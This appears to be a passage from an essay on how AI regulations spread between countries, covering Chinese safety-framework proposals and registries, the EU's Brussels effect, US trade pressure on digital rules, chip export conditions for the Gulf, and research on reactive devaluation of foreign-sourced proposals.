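The proposal meets Acharya's conditions fairly well. It would add to the CAC's authority, and it builds on an existing registration system. Its advocates are a weaker point. Four of the six authors work or study at Chinese universities, but British fellowship programmes supported the two lead authors, and an opponent could use that to dismiss them as outsiders. This would be harder to do with Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, prominent Chinese experts who signed a 2024 call for AI emergency preparedness.

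### What China has adopted on frontier risks

Chinese authorities, laboratories and companies have produced several documents that bear on the proposal. They differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Registration and assessment before release, covering political content, discrimination and individual rights |
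| Basic Security Requirements (April 2025) | Recommended standard that spells out the assessment | Training-data records and tests for 31 risks, mostly about content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised September 2025) | Guidance | Risks that include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control |
| Emergency Response Guidelines (September 2025) | Guidance | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity, with steps for each phase of an emergency |
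| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024, updated July 2025) | Voluntary company pledge | Testing before release and, since the update, misuse in "frontier fields" |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Voluntary model policy by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "Yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control |

In China, the rules companies must meet before release mainly concern content, while the documents on catastrophic risks are guidance or pledges. The country's standards committee, TC260, came closer to including catastrophic risks in the release rules in February 2024. In a draft of the Basic Security Requirements, it told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard concentrates on content. Zhang and colleagues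 treat the draft as a precedent to build on, and they don't indicate that anyone opposed the passage for sounding foreign.

As of spring 2026, China's legislature had not passed a national AI law, although the State Council had repeatedly signalled that one was coming. In February and March 2026, Chinese agencies used the warning side of the emergency system to issue alerts about security risks in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. These alerts concerned software that people were already using, whereas a safety framework is supposed to catch problems before release. No Chinese regulator had made registration depend on dangerous-capability tests, so the proposal shows how a government could rebuild a foreign rule, but not yet whether doing so prevents a backlash.

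### Chinese tools without Chinese politics

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues for borrowing in the other direction. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he writes that countries with incompatible values can still learn from the "content-agnostic structure" of each other's rules. For example, a disclosure form or an audit that helps an authoritarian government control speech can help a democracy oversee automated decisions.

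Chinese regulators already borrow in this way. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that Chinese academics, journalists and companies had closely followed foreign debates, including one on New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms. He considers Chinese regulators' willingness to adapt ideas from geopolitical friends or foes an advantage. The regulators also adopted the term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had popularised in place of the more alarming "deepfakes". Sheehan wants American policymakers to be equally willing to learn, though many in Washington are hostile to any praise of Chinese rules.

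His main example is the algorithm registry, which China created with its rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022. Developers must file if their algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Sheehan and Du worked out what the filing contains from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies have to name each dataset they trained on and its source, declare whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload an assessment of its security. They don't appear to hand over their code. The public sees much less. In August 2022 the CAC released the first 30 filings. In one of them, Weibo described its "hot search" list as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by a coefficient, which an outsider could have guessed.

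The Chinese government then reused the registry for synthetic media and generative AI. Sheehan compares it to scaffolding, because officials can attach each new rule to a filing system that companies already know. Officials also learn from the meetings that result from the filings. The system burdens companies, some of which have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

To remove censorship from the registry, Americans would have to cut the phrases about socialist values and also replace the registration trigger and the list of risks. The current trigger is an algorithm's power to influence the public, and the Chinese state decides what counts as a "security" risk in the self-assessment. A new trigger could be the computing power used in training. Americans would keep the standard form, the list of datasets and their sources, the declaration about personal data, the empty slot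 for another kind of assessment, and the practice of giving the regulator more detail than the public.

What is left doesn't look distinctively Chinese. Sheehan and Du compare the filings to model cards, which are short public descriptions of AI models proposed by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, and to transparency duties in the EU's Digital Services Act. An American legislator could propose the same form and cite only those two examples. The lesson particular to China is to build one filing system early, reuse it, and let officials learn on the job. Even that lesson is uncertain, because Sheehan admits that the information companies disclose may not prove useful to regulators.

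Other Chinese provisions are easier to adopt elsewhere. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a 2023 paper, criticises China's rules as instruments of Party control but argues that liberal democracies could test parts of them. These include labels on synthetic content, a duty to prompt users to get consent from people whose face or voice they edit, and complaint portals. Sheehan lists others, such as a right to turn off personalised recommendations and protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Each provision deals with a harm that people outside China also recognise, so other countries can adopt its purpose along with the rule.

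In their Chinese proposal on safety frameworks, Zhang and colleagues keep a foreign purpose and replace the form. Sheehan does the reverse with the registry, keeping much of its form for a new purpose. If people react to what looks foreign, the registry should provoke them more, because Americans would be keeping the form, which is the visible part.

### A test of functional equivalence

Drafters can check whether a rebuilt rule keeps the original's function by comparing the two on four points: which actors they bind, what event triggers the duty, what evidence it produces, and what follows if the evidence is bad. The table applies this test to the EU's version of the safety-framework duty and to Zhang and colleagues' proposal.

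| Point | EU duty | Chinese proposal | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Developers of the most capable models, mainly identified by computing power | Providers of registered public-facing services | Partial |
| Trigger | A model is about to reach the market | A company seeks registration before public release | Close |
| Evidence | A framework and test results for the regulator, with summaries for the public where necessary | A framework and test results for the regulator | Close |
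| Consequence | The developer decides whether to proceed, and the regulator can fine it | The regulator can refuse registration | Stricter in China |

The most serious difference is in which companies the rules cover. Unless drafters added a threshold, a company with a modest chatbot would have to write a safety framework, while a developer that kept a powerful model for its own use could escape the duty. The difference in consequences may matter less. If a failed test delays the release in both places, the two rules have the same effect on behaviour, even if a company decides in one and an official in the other.

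The result also depends on which original the drafters choose. Compared with California's law, the Chinese version would fail on evidence, because California's law is meant to let outsiders read the framework, while under the proposal companies would only have to file it. Compared with the Chinese registry, an American registry without censorship would fail on both actor and trigger, though its supporters would welcome those differences.

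A rule that satisfies all four points is equivalent in design, but its effect depends on whether companies run honest tests and officials act on the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may underreport what they find, that government requirements can become rigid, and that capability tests may miss dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Who chooses the purpose

Each of these comparisons assumes that somebody has decided what the rule is for. Critics of functionalism reply that this decision is never neutral. Most rules do several things at once, and choosing one of them as the function settles much of the argument in advance.

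Ralf Michaels, a German legal scholar, partly agrees. In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (2006), he examines the different ways lawyers use the method and concludes that functional equivalence is the soundest version of it. He considers it a strong tool for understanding, comparing and criticising different laws, but a weak one for evaluating or unifying them. A functionalist can therefore use the method to show that two rules solve the same problem, but not to prove that this was the problem worth solving.

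The word *anquan* in Chinese AI law illustrates the difficulty. Sheehan notes that it can mean either "safety" or "security". An American engineer and a CAC official could agree that a model must pass an *anquan* assessment while the engineer is thinking of pathogens and the official is thinking of political stability.

Under the proposal for safety frameworks, a company would submit its model for tests on biological weapons and on forbidden speech, and the same regulator could refuse registration on either ground. Someone who cares only about dangerous capabilities would count the new weapons tests as a success, but a Chinese dissident might see a censor with more power and a better excuse for using it. Acharya's account predicts this result, because local leaders adopt foreign norms partly to strengthen the institutions they already have.

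Drafters can reduce the problem by defining the purpose narrowly before they compare any rules, and by naming the effects they don't want. "Find out before release whether the model helps an amateur make a pathogen, and delay the release if it does" is much harder to apply to other aims than "ensure that AI is safe". They could also have a separate body with no role in censorship run the new tests. In China, however, that body would lack the power over companies that made the CAC attractive, so the separation could weaken the safety purpose that the drafters set out to keep.

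## The view that power decides which AI rules spread

Watson, Legrand and the functionalists disagree about how governments should draft a borrowed rule, but all assume that governments can choose what to borrow. Scholars who study economic power doubt this. In their view, governments adopt a foreign rule when a large market or essential supplier makes refusal too expensive, and drop their own rules for the same reason. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, names the United States, China and Europe as the three powers that still set the limits of digital governance for everyone else.

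Suppose a country's software companies earn half their income in Europe and its data centres run on American chips. If the EU demands a safety framework, the companies will write one whatever their own parliament does. If the US government dislikes the country's AI law and threatens a tariff, ministers will weigh the value of the law against the value of the exports. The law's wording hardly affects either decision. A local name for the duty doesn't protect a company from a European fine, and a trade official who objects to what a rule costs American firms will object just as much if the rule cites the local constitution. Voters may resent the foreign source, but on this view their resentment affects ministers' statements more than their decisions.

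Economic power can work through the market or through threats. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, which describes the article where law professor Anu Bradford introduced the term, distinguishes rules that spread because companies want to trade from rules that a government imposes by threatening or using sanctions. The EU has relied mainly on its market to spread its digital rules, while the United States has mainly used threats to hold such rules back.

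### How the Brussels effect works

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad through the pull of the EU market, by company practice or by imitation in law. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it, all of which must hold:

- **Market size.** The regulating power has so many wealthy consumers that few global companies can afford to stay away.
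- **Regulatory capacity.** It has built institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them.
- **Stringency.** Its politicians want strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard will usually meet everyone else's too.
- **Inelastic targets.** Whatever it regulates can't move away. Investors can take their money out of a strict financial centre, but European consumers stay in Europe, so anyone who wants to sell to them must follow European rules.
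- **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

Bradford thinks the last condition explains the most. Sometimes the law makes a company's conduct indivisible, as with a global merger, which the parties can't complete in some countries and abandon in others. In other cases separate versions are technically difficult or cost too much. A company may also want a single global brand, and may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than it protects Europeans.

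Bradford uses "de facto Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules outside Europe when no local law requires it, and "de jure Brussels effect" for foreign governments passing similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because companies that already pay to comply may lobby for the same rules at home. Governments also copy EU laws to save themselves work, and copying is easier because EU legislators write precise texts in many languages. But Bradford adds that foreign governments are comfortable copying the EU only because their own citizens see it as a good example. Her explanation of the de jure effect therefore depends partly on what the public thinks of the EU, a factor the pure power view treats as unimportant.

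The duty to write and follow a safety framework only partly meets the fifth condition. A developer usually trains one model and offers it in many countries, so a biological-weapons test run for the EU's AI Office also covers the model that Brazilians and Americans use. The release is much easier to divide, because the company can keep the model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere if the test goes badly. Bradford's theory would therefore predict that testing spreads more widely than the delays that should follow a failed test.

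### What companies outside Europe have done

In 2022 *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* applied similar conditions to the draft AI Act. It predicted that companies would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to customers outside the EU, especially for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. If engineers have to build a requirement into a product early, a company that wants a looser version for other markets must maintain two sets of technology. The paper predicted a weaker effect for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so even if the forecast is correct, it covers only a modest part of the industry.

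The best available figures on company behaviour include few non-EU companies that cite the EU AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act in their public disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 96 non-EU companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Roughly a third of these are American.

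Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but being based abroad doesn't prove this, because the Act reaches beyond the EU's borders. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, counts four "Brussels effects" and treats this extraterritorial reach as a separate one. A Californian company that follows the Act for its German customers may simply be obeying a law that applies to it. It would be an example of Bradford's de facto effect only if it gave its American customers the same protection, which a count of companies that mention the Act can't establish. The survey also found that only 12.4 percent of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, so a firm can cite the Act and still do little of what lawmakers wanted.

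*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the same data to argue that the Act may become the global default. It concedes that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services or making Europe-only versions. If they do the same with AI, the fifth condition will not be met.

The evidence is better for the largest developers. According to Hajdari, the Foundation reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice to keep access to the European market. That supports the power view, though some developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. The European market may have given them a reason to keep a promise they had already made.

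### The few countries that have followed the AI Act

Foreign legislatures have been slower than companies. Writing in 2025, Anda Bologa of the Washington think tank CEPA found that the AI Act had inspired few other countries. Peru had passed laws that echoed it, and Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. Vietnam has since passed a law that, like the AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk.

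| Country | Resemblance to the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | A general AI law with duties that depend on risk | Enacted in December 2025, in force since March 2026 |
| Peru | A short law of 2023, with later rules that sort uses by risk | Enacted, with implementing rules issued in September 2025 |
| Brazil | A bill with categories for excessive, high and lower risk | Approved by the Senate in December 2024, still before the lower house in November 2026 |
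| Canada | A bill with duties for "high-impact" systems | Lapsed in January 2025 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but CEPA notes that it leaves out the EU's heavy checks before launch. Norway is putting the EU's AI Act itself into national law as part of a wider arrangement for access to the EU's single market, so it is a special case of dependence.

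Brazil's bill shows that a law based on a European model can be delayed for a long time without being rejected. Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the speaker of the lower house, Hugo Motta, promised a vote that month. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that in November the committee was still waiting for its lead member's opinion. Any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate, and most of its provisions would start only 730 days after publication. The deputies have evidently not hurried, despite the pull of the European market. Canada's case is weaker evidence either way, because its bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament as he prepared to resign.

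CEPA gives three reasons for the lack of imitators. First, the Act is complicated because it combines product checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Second, EU legislators finished it before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Third, companies must pay for much of the compliance work before launching a product, while Britain and Japan let them release it first and observe the results.

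Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expects other countries to imitate the Act less than they imitated the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Almada distinguishes friction, such as a shortage of officials who could apply the Act's technical rules, from active resistance. Resistance comes from companies that find the rules too burdensome and from legislators who want a local solution or prefer to follow another ally.

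Almada also draws on his earlier work with Anca Radu on the Act's product-safety design. The EU has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so its lawmakers used their powers over the single market to write a product-safety law. Other countries don't have this constraint and can regulate the harm to rights directly. A company could then satisfy the EU and still break a stricter law elsewhere, which would weaken Bradford's third condition. This argument is stronger for hiring or policing software than for safety frameworks, because few governments demand more of the largest models than the EU does. Almada and Radu still expected some of the Act's strictest provisions to spread.

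Researchers also disagree about whether "spread" is the right description. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that governments facing an uncertain technology will watch one another and copy selectively, with nobody in charge. He finds the Act mostly procedural and open-ended, so it offers other countries less of a finished standard to adopt. Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, reach the opposite conclusion. They find that some countries have adopted provisions of the Act and that ASEAN has put elements of it into its policy documents. But they compared legal texts, and similar texts can't show whether a government felt pressure, admired the EU or read the same experts. ASEAN can also agree with the EU more easily in these documents, because they set out cooperation and don't impose fines.

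A difference between the GDPR and the AI Act helps explain why few countries have copied the AI Act. A country that passes a data-protection law close to the GDPR can make it easier for its companies to receive personal data from Europe, which Crum gives as a reason governments adopted the GDPR's standards. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit. A Brazilian exporter can comply with it without a Brazilian AI law, so the Brazilian legislature loses little by waiting. The power view therefore implies that the EU's market should change what exporters do without leading most parliaments to copy the Act, and the record so far fits that.

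### American threats against digital rules

Bradford argued in the abstract of her original 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, that other states can do little to constrain the EU's regulatory power. The Trump administration has been testing this claim. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes a shift in US federal policy from leaving AI to the market towards asserting state influence. Abroad, Washington's main instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. Almost all the disputes so far concern taxes, competition and online platforms, so they show how far governments yield to pressure but are only indirect evidence about AI safety rules.

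Canada gave way fastest. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on digital services, and within days the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that a year later he threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes of this kind.

The EU's own laws have been harder to change. In the 2025 trade agreement, the EU promised not to introduce "network usage fees", which telecom companies would charge American firms for heavy traffic, but this promise left existing laws in place. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat rivals. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American legislators were already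 asking for a Section 301 investigation of that law and of the EU's rules on online content. Trump then announced an investigation, CBS News reported on 24 July in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He was also considering a tariff, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026).

Four months later, the threat had still not been carried out. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a partisan article published on 28 November, urged Trump to formally open the investigation. But the threat of a tariff can influence officials even if the tariff is never imposed. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that tariff threats had affected the Commission's handling of cases against American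 companies for 18 months. An unnamed European official said that officials avoided unnecessary provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure kept Brussels from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true, since the Commission can open a case and then handle it more gently.

South Korea made its concession in a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, promising that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its digital laws, including those on network fees and online platforms. It also promised to ease the transfer of data across borders. The Korean broadcaster SBS said in *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* that Washington had reportedly threatened a Section 301 investigation during the talks. South Korea also agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States,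 and the American tariff on its goods fell from 25 to 15 percent.

Even after the promise, American officials complained about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer with an American parent company. SBS, citing Politico, reported that by 22 November 2026 they were preparing to investigate digital rules in South Korea, the EU and Australia. The AI Basic Act had come into force two months after the joint statement. The Act and the promise may have been able to coexist because the clause prohibits discrimination and "unnecessary" barriers, so a duty that applies equally to Korean and American developers gives Washington less to object to. Even under pressure, therefore, drafters have some reason to care about how they write rules, especially thresholds that happen to catch only American firms.

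On 15 July 2026 the US Trade Representative announced a 25 percent duty on certain Brazilian goods after a Section 301 inquiry that covered digital trade and electronic payments. The announcement didn't mention Brazil's bill on competition among large platforms, but eight days later 20 Republican members of Congress asked to include the bill in trade talks, as The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reports. Motta cancelled a vote in November because the parties had not agreed. On 3 December the lower house passed the bill by 311 votes to 160, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026), and it now needs the Senate's approval.

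### Did Washington delay the EU's high-risk duties?

The most important claim about American pressure on AI law is that it led the EU to postpone its high-risk duties by at least 16 months. In January 2026, before legislators had adopted the change, Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) stated that the EU was pausing some restrictions under pressure from the Trump administration, but it gave no evidence for the cause. Crum had written in 2025 that American pressure, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider a pause. This account is more plausible, but it makes the American contribution hard to isolate.

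The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, likewise attributes the delay to a gap between what the EU wanted to regulate and what its institutions could manage. Officials would have had a motive to give a technical reason even if they also feared tariffs, so their statement doesn't settle whether that fear contributed to the delay.

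The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which many European companies make or use, but left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. If Washington had dictated the delay, it would probably have protected the American developers first. American pressure may still have helped the European companies that wanted more time. For now, it is only alleged to have caused the delay. Records of the Commission's discussions could show whether officials raised the threat of tariffs when they chose the new dates.

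### Security conditions on chips for the Gulf

Advanced chips give the United States more leverage than access to its market does, because a country that can't buy from Nvidia has few good alternatives. Since 2023 it has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to the Gulf. Its main demand has been that neither the chips nor the technology built on them reach China.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close ties to Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, under a binding security agreement developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000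 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet American security and reporting requirements.

This case is the clearest support for the power view. A foreign government set a rule, and a company changed its suppliers to satisfy it. Since the conditions came through licences and contracts, nobody had to fit them into local law or persuade a parliament. Opponents had no bill to attack and little text to quote, because much of the detail is confidential.

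But the conditions protect chips from theft and diversion. They aren't a safety framework, and a company could meet them and still train a model without testing whether it can help with pathogens. Washington could in principle add such a test to a licence, and a data-centre operator that needed the chips would probably agree to it. The requirement would last only as long as American policy did, which may not be long. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip limits and security conditions in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind them. A rule that depends on a supplier's leverage can also stop working when the buyer finds another supplier.

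### Whether visible pressure creates resistance

A government that gives way to an open threat looks weak at home, so pressure might provoke the opposition it was meant to overcome. Brazil seems to offer the best example, because its deputies passed the platform bill less than five months after the American tariff, but it is less convincing because the bill was already advancing before the tariff. The government had sent it to the lower house in September 2025, and deputies had voted to speed it up in March 2026. In the debate, the deputy in charge of the bill talked about small shops and software developers, and Motta talked about fair competition. The vote shows that a 25 percent tariff did not stop the bill, but showing that the tariff helped it would require evidence that deputies changed sides because of the tariff.

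Brazilian leaders use the language of sovereignty. At a forum in Lisbon in June 2026, the Supreme Court judge Gilmar Mendes accused large technology companies of wanting states to bow to them, according to Correio Braziliense. Mendes was attacking companies, not American trade policy. At the same forum, Motta promised the June vote on the AI bill, but the vote never took place. Anger at foreign technology companies was not enough to get a European-style AI law through the lower house.

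Europe's documented response has been to reduce its dependence on the United States. The EU has proposed a "Tech Sovereignty Package" and is spending billions of euros on AI infrastructure and cloud services, which Townhall presents as an attempt to replace American suppliers. Townhall also reports that a European Parliament committee took up amendments in November that could allow the network fees the EU had promised to avoid. The Commission also planned limits on children's use of social media despite American opposition, though Mediafax describes them as milder than those in Britain or Australia. None of these measures makes the AI Act stricter, but if the spending succeeds, the United States will have less leverage over the EU.

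There is less evidence from Asia. South Korea signed the clause that Washington wanted and kept its AI law, and SBS describes more worry about new tariffs than defiance. That fits a government that concedes what it must and otherwise carries on quietly. Politicians announce resistance and tend to hide concessions, so a list of public reactions will make pressure look less effective than it is. If a ministry never drafts an AI law because it fears a tariff, for example, researchers have no bill to count.

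Resistance to the United States doesn't necessarily help the EU either. Almada expects that legislators who care about digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid the EU's model too. American lobbyists have tried to use that concern in Brazil. In November Lambrini Kolios, who directs the US Chamber of Commerce's Brazil council, said that the platform bill was "repeating Europe's mistakes". Her argument did not prevent the vote. Brazil's banking federation and national confederation of industry dropped their opposition once the revised bill made clear that it would not affect banks and manufacturers. They had objected to the bill's coverage, and the revision met that objection without making the bill look any less European.

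## What makes a rule seem foreign, and whether that alone turns people against it

In Brazil, Kolios attacked the platform bill by saying that it repeated Europe's mistakes. An attack like hers works only if listeners believe that the rule came from abroad and think worse of it for that reason. Few voters read bills, so most learn where a rule came from through a visible sign, or from a politician who points one out.

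### Signs that a rule came from abroad

Five signs can make an AI rule seem foreign:

- Its text or its supporters name a foreign source.
- It uses foreign or untranslated terms.
- It creates a type of regulator that the country hasn't had before.
- Foreigners paid for the work behind it or advised on it.
- The source is a rival and not an ally.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the US Senate's Commerce Committee, used the first four in a letter to the Attorney General on 21 November 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He asked about possible breaches of the Foreign Agents Registration Act by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco on safety frameworks. The Act lets foreigners promote policies in the United States, but anyone who does political work there for a foreign principal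 must register and disclose it.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz described the EU's AI Act, accused the Biden administration of imposing "similar censorship-enabling restrictions", and cited an agreement with Britain on evaluating models and a treaty on AI with the EU and ten other states. The release warned that copying the European approach would hurt the technology industry in Texas. But EU negotiators had used Biden's computing threshold as a benchmark, so the EU had also borrowed from the United States. Few listeners will check where a rule came from, so a politician can call it foreign even when its history is partly domestic.

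Terms like the Chinese *anquan* or the EU's CE mark are easy to recognise as foreign, though probably easier for trade lawyers than for voters. Ordinary English words can also become suspect. Cruz put quotation marks around "risks", "safety" and "standards", treating them as the jargon of a foreign movement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that such differences in vocabulary hide shared fears of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. This slightly overstates the overlap, because the American state bills leave out mass manipulation, so some of the difference in language reflects a difference in what the rules cover.

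Cruz's example of an unfamiliar regulator was the UK's AI Safety Institute. He called it Britain's "AI regulator", although it tested models and had no power to order a company to do anything. He also warned of "unelected bureaucrats" who would oversee developers. Whether a regulator seems foreign depends on what people compare it to. Americans already accept that a federal agency must approve a new medicine before anyone sells it, so a drafter who wanted the same for AI models could cite that as a domestic precedent. The Trump administration avoided the question in its executive order of June 2026. According to GCSP, the order lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and rejects compulsory licensing.

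Cruz focused mainly on the advisers. He wrote that most of GovAI's officers and directors were foreign citizens, that its leaders lived in Britain and that its American branch had only a "virtual office". GovAI had nevertheless commented on federal consultations, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and a draft federal guideline on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. Cruz did not identify a foreign government that had directed or paid for any of this. The closest link he cited was a research collaboration with the British institute. He also objected at length to the content of the rules, which he thought would allow censorship and slow American companies in their race with China. The letter is good evidence that a senator considered foreign origin worth publicising, but we can't tell from it how much he would have minded the same rules from an American source.

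### Chinese rules in Washington

The fifth sign is that the rule comes from a rival country. This is hard to illustrate with an American bill because American legislators rarely cite Chinese AI rules as a model. Sheehan, who wants those legislators to borrow from the Chinese registry, complained in 2023 that foreign commentators usually dismissed China's AI rules as irrelevant or used them as a prop in their own political arguments.

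Cruz's letter fits that complaint. He wrote that China was building its own AI ecosystems "[r]ather than putting onerous, unnecessary regulations on AI development", although China's registration rules for public-facing models were already in force. American politicians often cite China as a reason to regulate less, and that argument is weaker if China regulates too. A legislator who praised the registry would therefore face two objections, that the Chinese rules serve censorship and that they don't seriously restrain anybody.

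This hostility probably keeps people from drafting bills based on Chinese rules, so a lack of attacks on such bills wouldn't mean that Americans don't care where a rule comes from.

### Renamed institutes and a dialogue with two names

CSIS lists several name changes that look more like a retreat from the word "safety" than an attempt to hide where something came from. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though it had founded the institute itself and had no foreign origin to disguise. The international meeting that Britain first hosted in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

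The American renaming is less clear-cut because the administration changed the name and declared its opposition to foreign rules in the same announcement. In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety", a word Cruz had associated with Europeans, when it announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also gave the Center the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Officials in Washington now prefer to talk about security, a word CSIS counted 55 times in the administration's AI Action Plan.

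In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, but each used its own name for them. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Each side could present the talks at home without adopting the other's phrase. Having two names does little harm to a series of meetings, but it would do more harm to a shared testing standard, because companies and officials would have to make sure that both names referred to the same tests.

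These choices suggest that officials expect names to matter. Experiments from other fields give some idea of whether the public reacts to a proposal's source.

### When an adversary makes the proposal

Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, by the psychologist Lee Ross (1995), describes the best-known demonstration, from his work with Constance Stillinger and others in the last years of the Cold War. Interviewers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 percent responded favourably, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from a group of unnamed analysts and 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

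Attributing the plan to a neutral source instead of Reagan lowered support by 10 percentage points, and attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by another 36. Most of the loss therefore came from the rival's name. The experiment didn't test a plan from an ally such as Britain, so it can't separate dislike of a rival from dislike of foreigners in general.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, the psychologists Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) reported three studies from the ongoing Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by Israeli negotiators lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each thought worse of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

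The second study also tested a proposal that participants thought came from Israel's own government, which was then dovish, or willing to make concessions. Arabs and Jewish hawks each considered it bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. Knowing that a proposal comes from their own government is therefore not enough to reassure people who distrust the politicians behind it. An American who dislikes California's Democrats may care very little that an AI rule comes from Sacramento rather than Brussels.

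It can be reasonable to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Someone who can't judge the details of an arms treaty may sensibly assume that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. The inference is stronger where one side's gain is the other's loss. Borrowed AI rules often involve no such conflict. The EU, for example, gains nothing obvious when Brazil tests models for dangerous capabilities. But a rule that delays American releases could help Chinese developers, so Americans would have some grounds for suspicion if Beijing urged them to adopt one, whatever the text said.

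In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently when they think an adversary wrote them. In AI law, a duty to take "appropriate" measures is much more open to a suspicious reading than a duty to run a named test. Precise drafting might therefore reduce reactive devaluation even if everybody knows where the rule came from. No one seems to have tested this with an AI rule.

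### When foreign examples raise support

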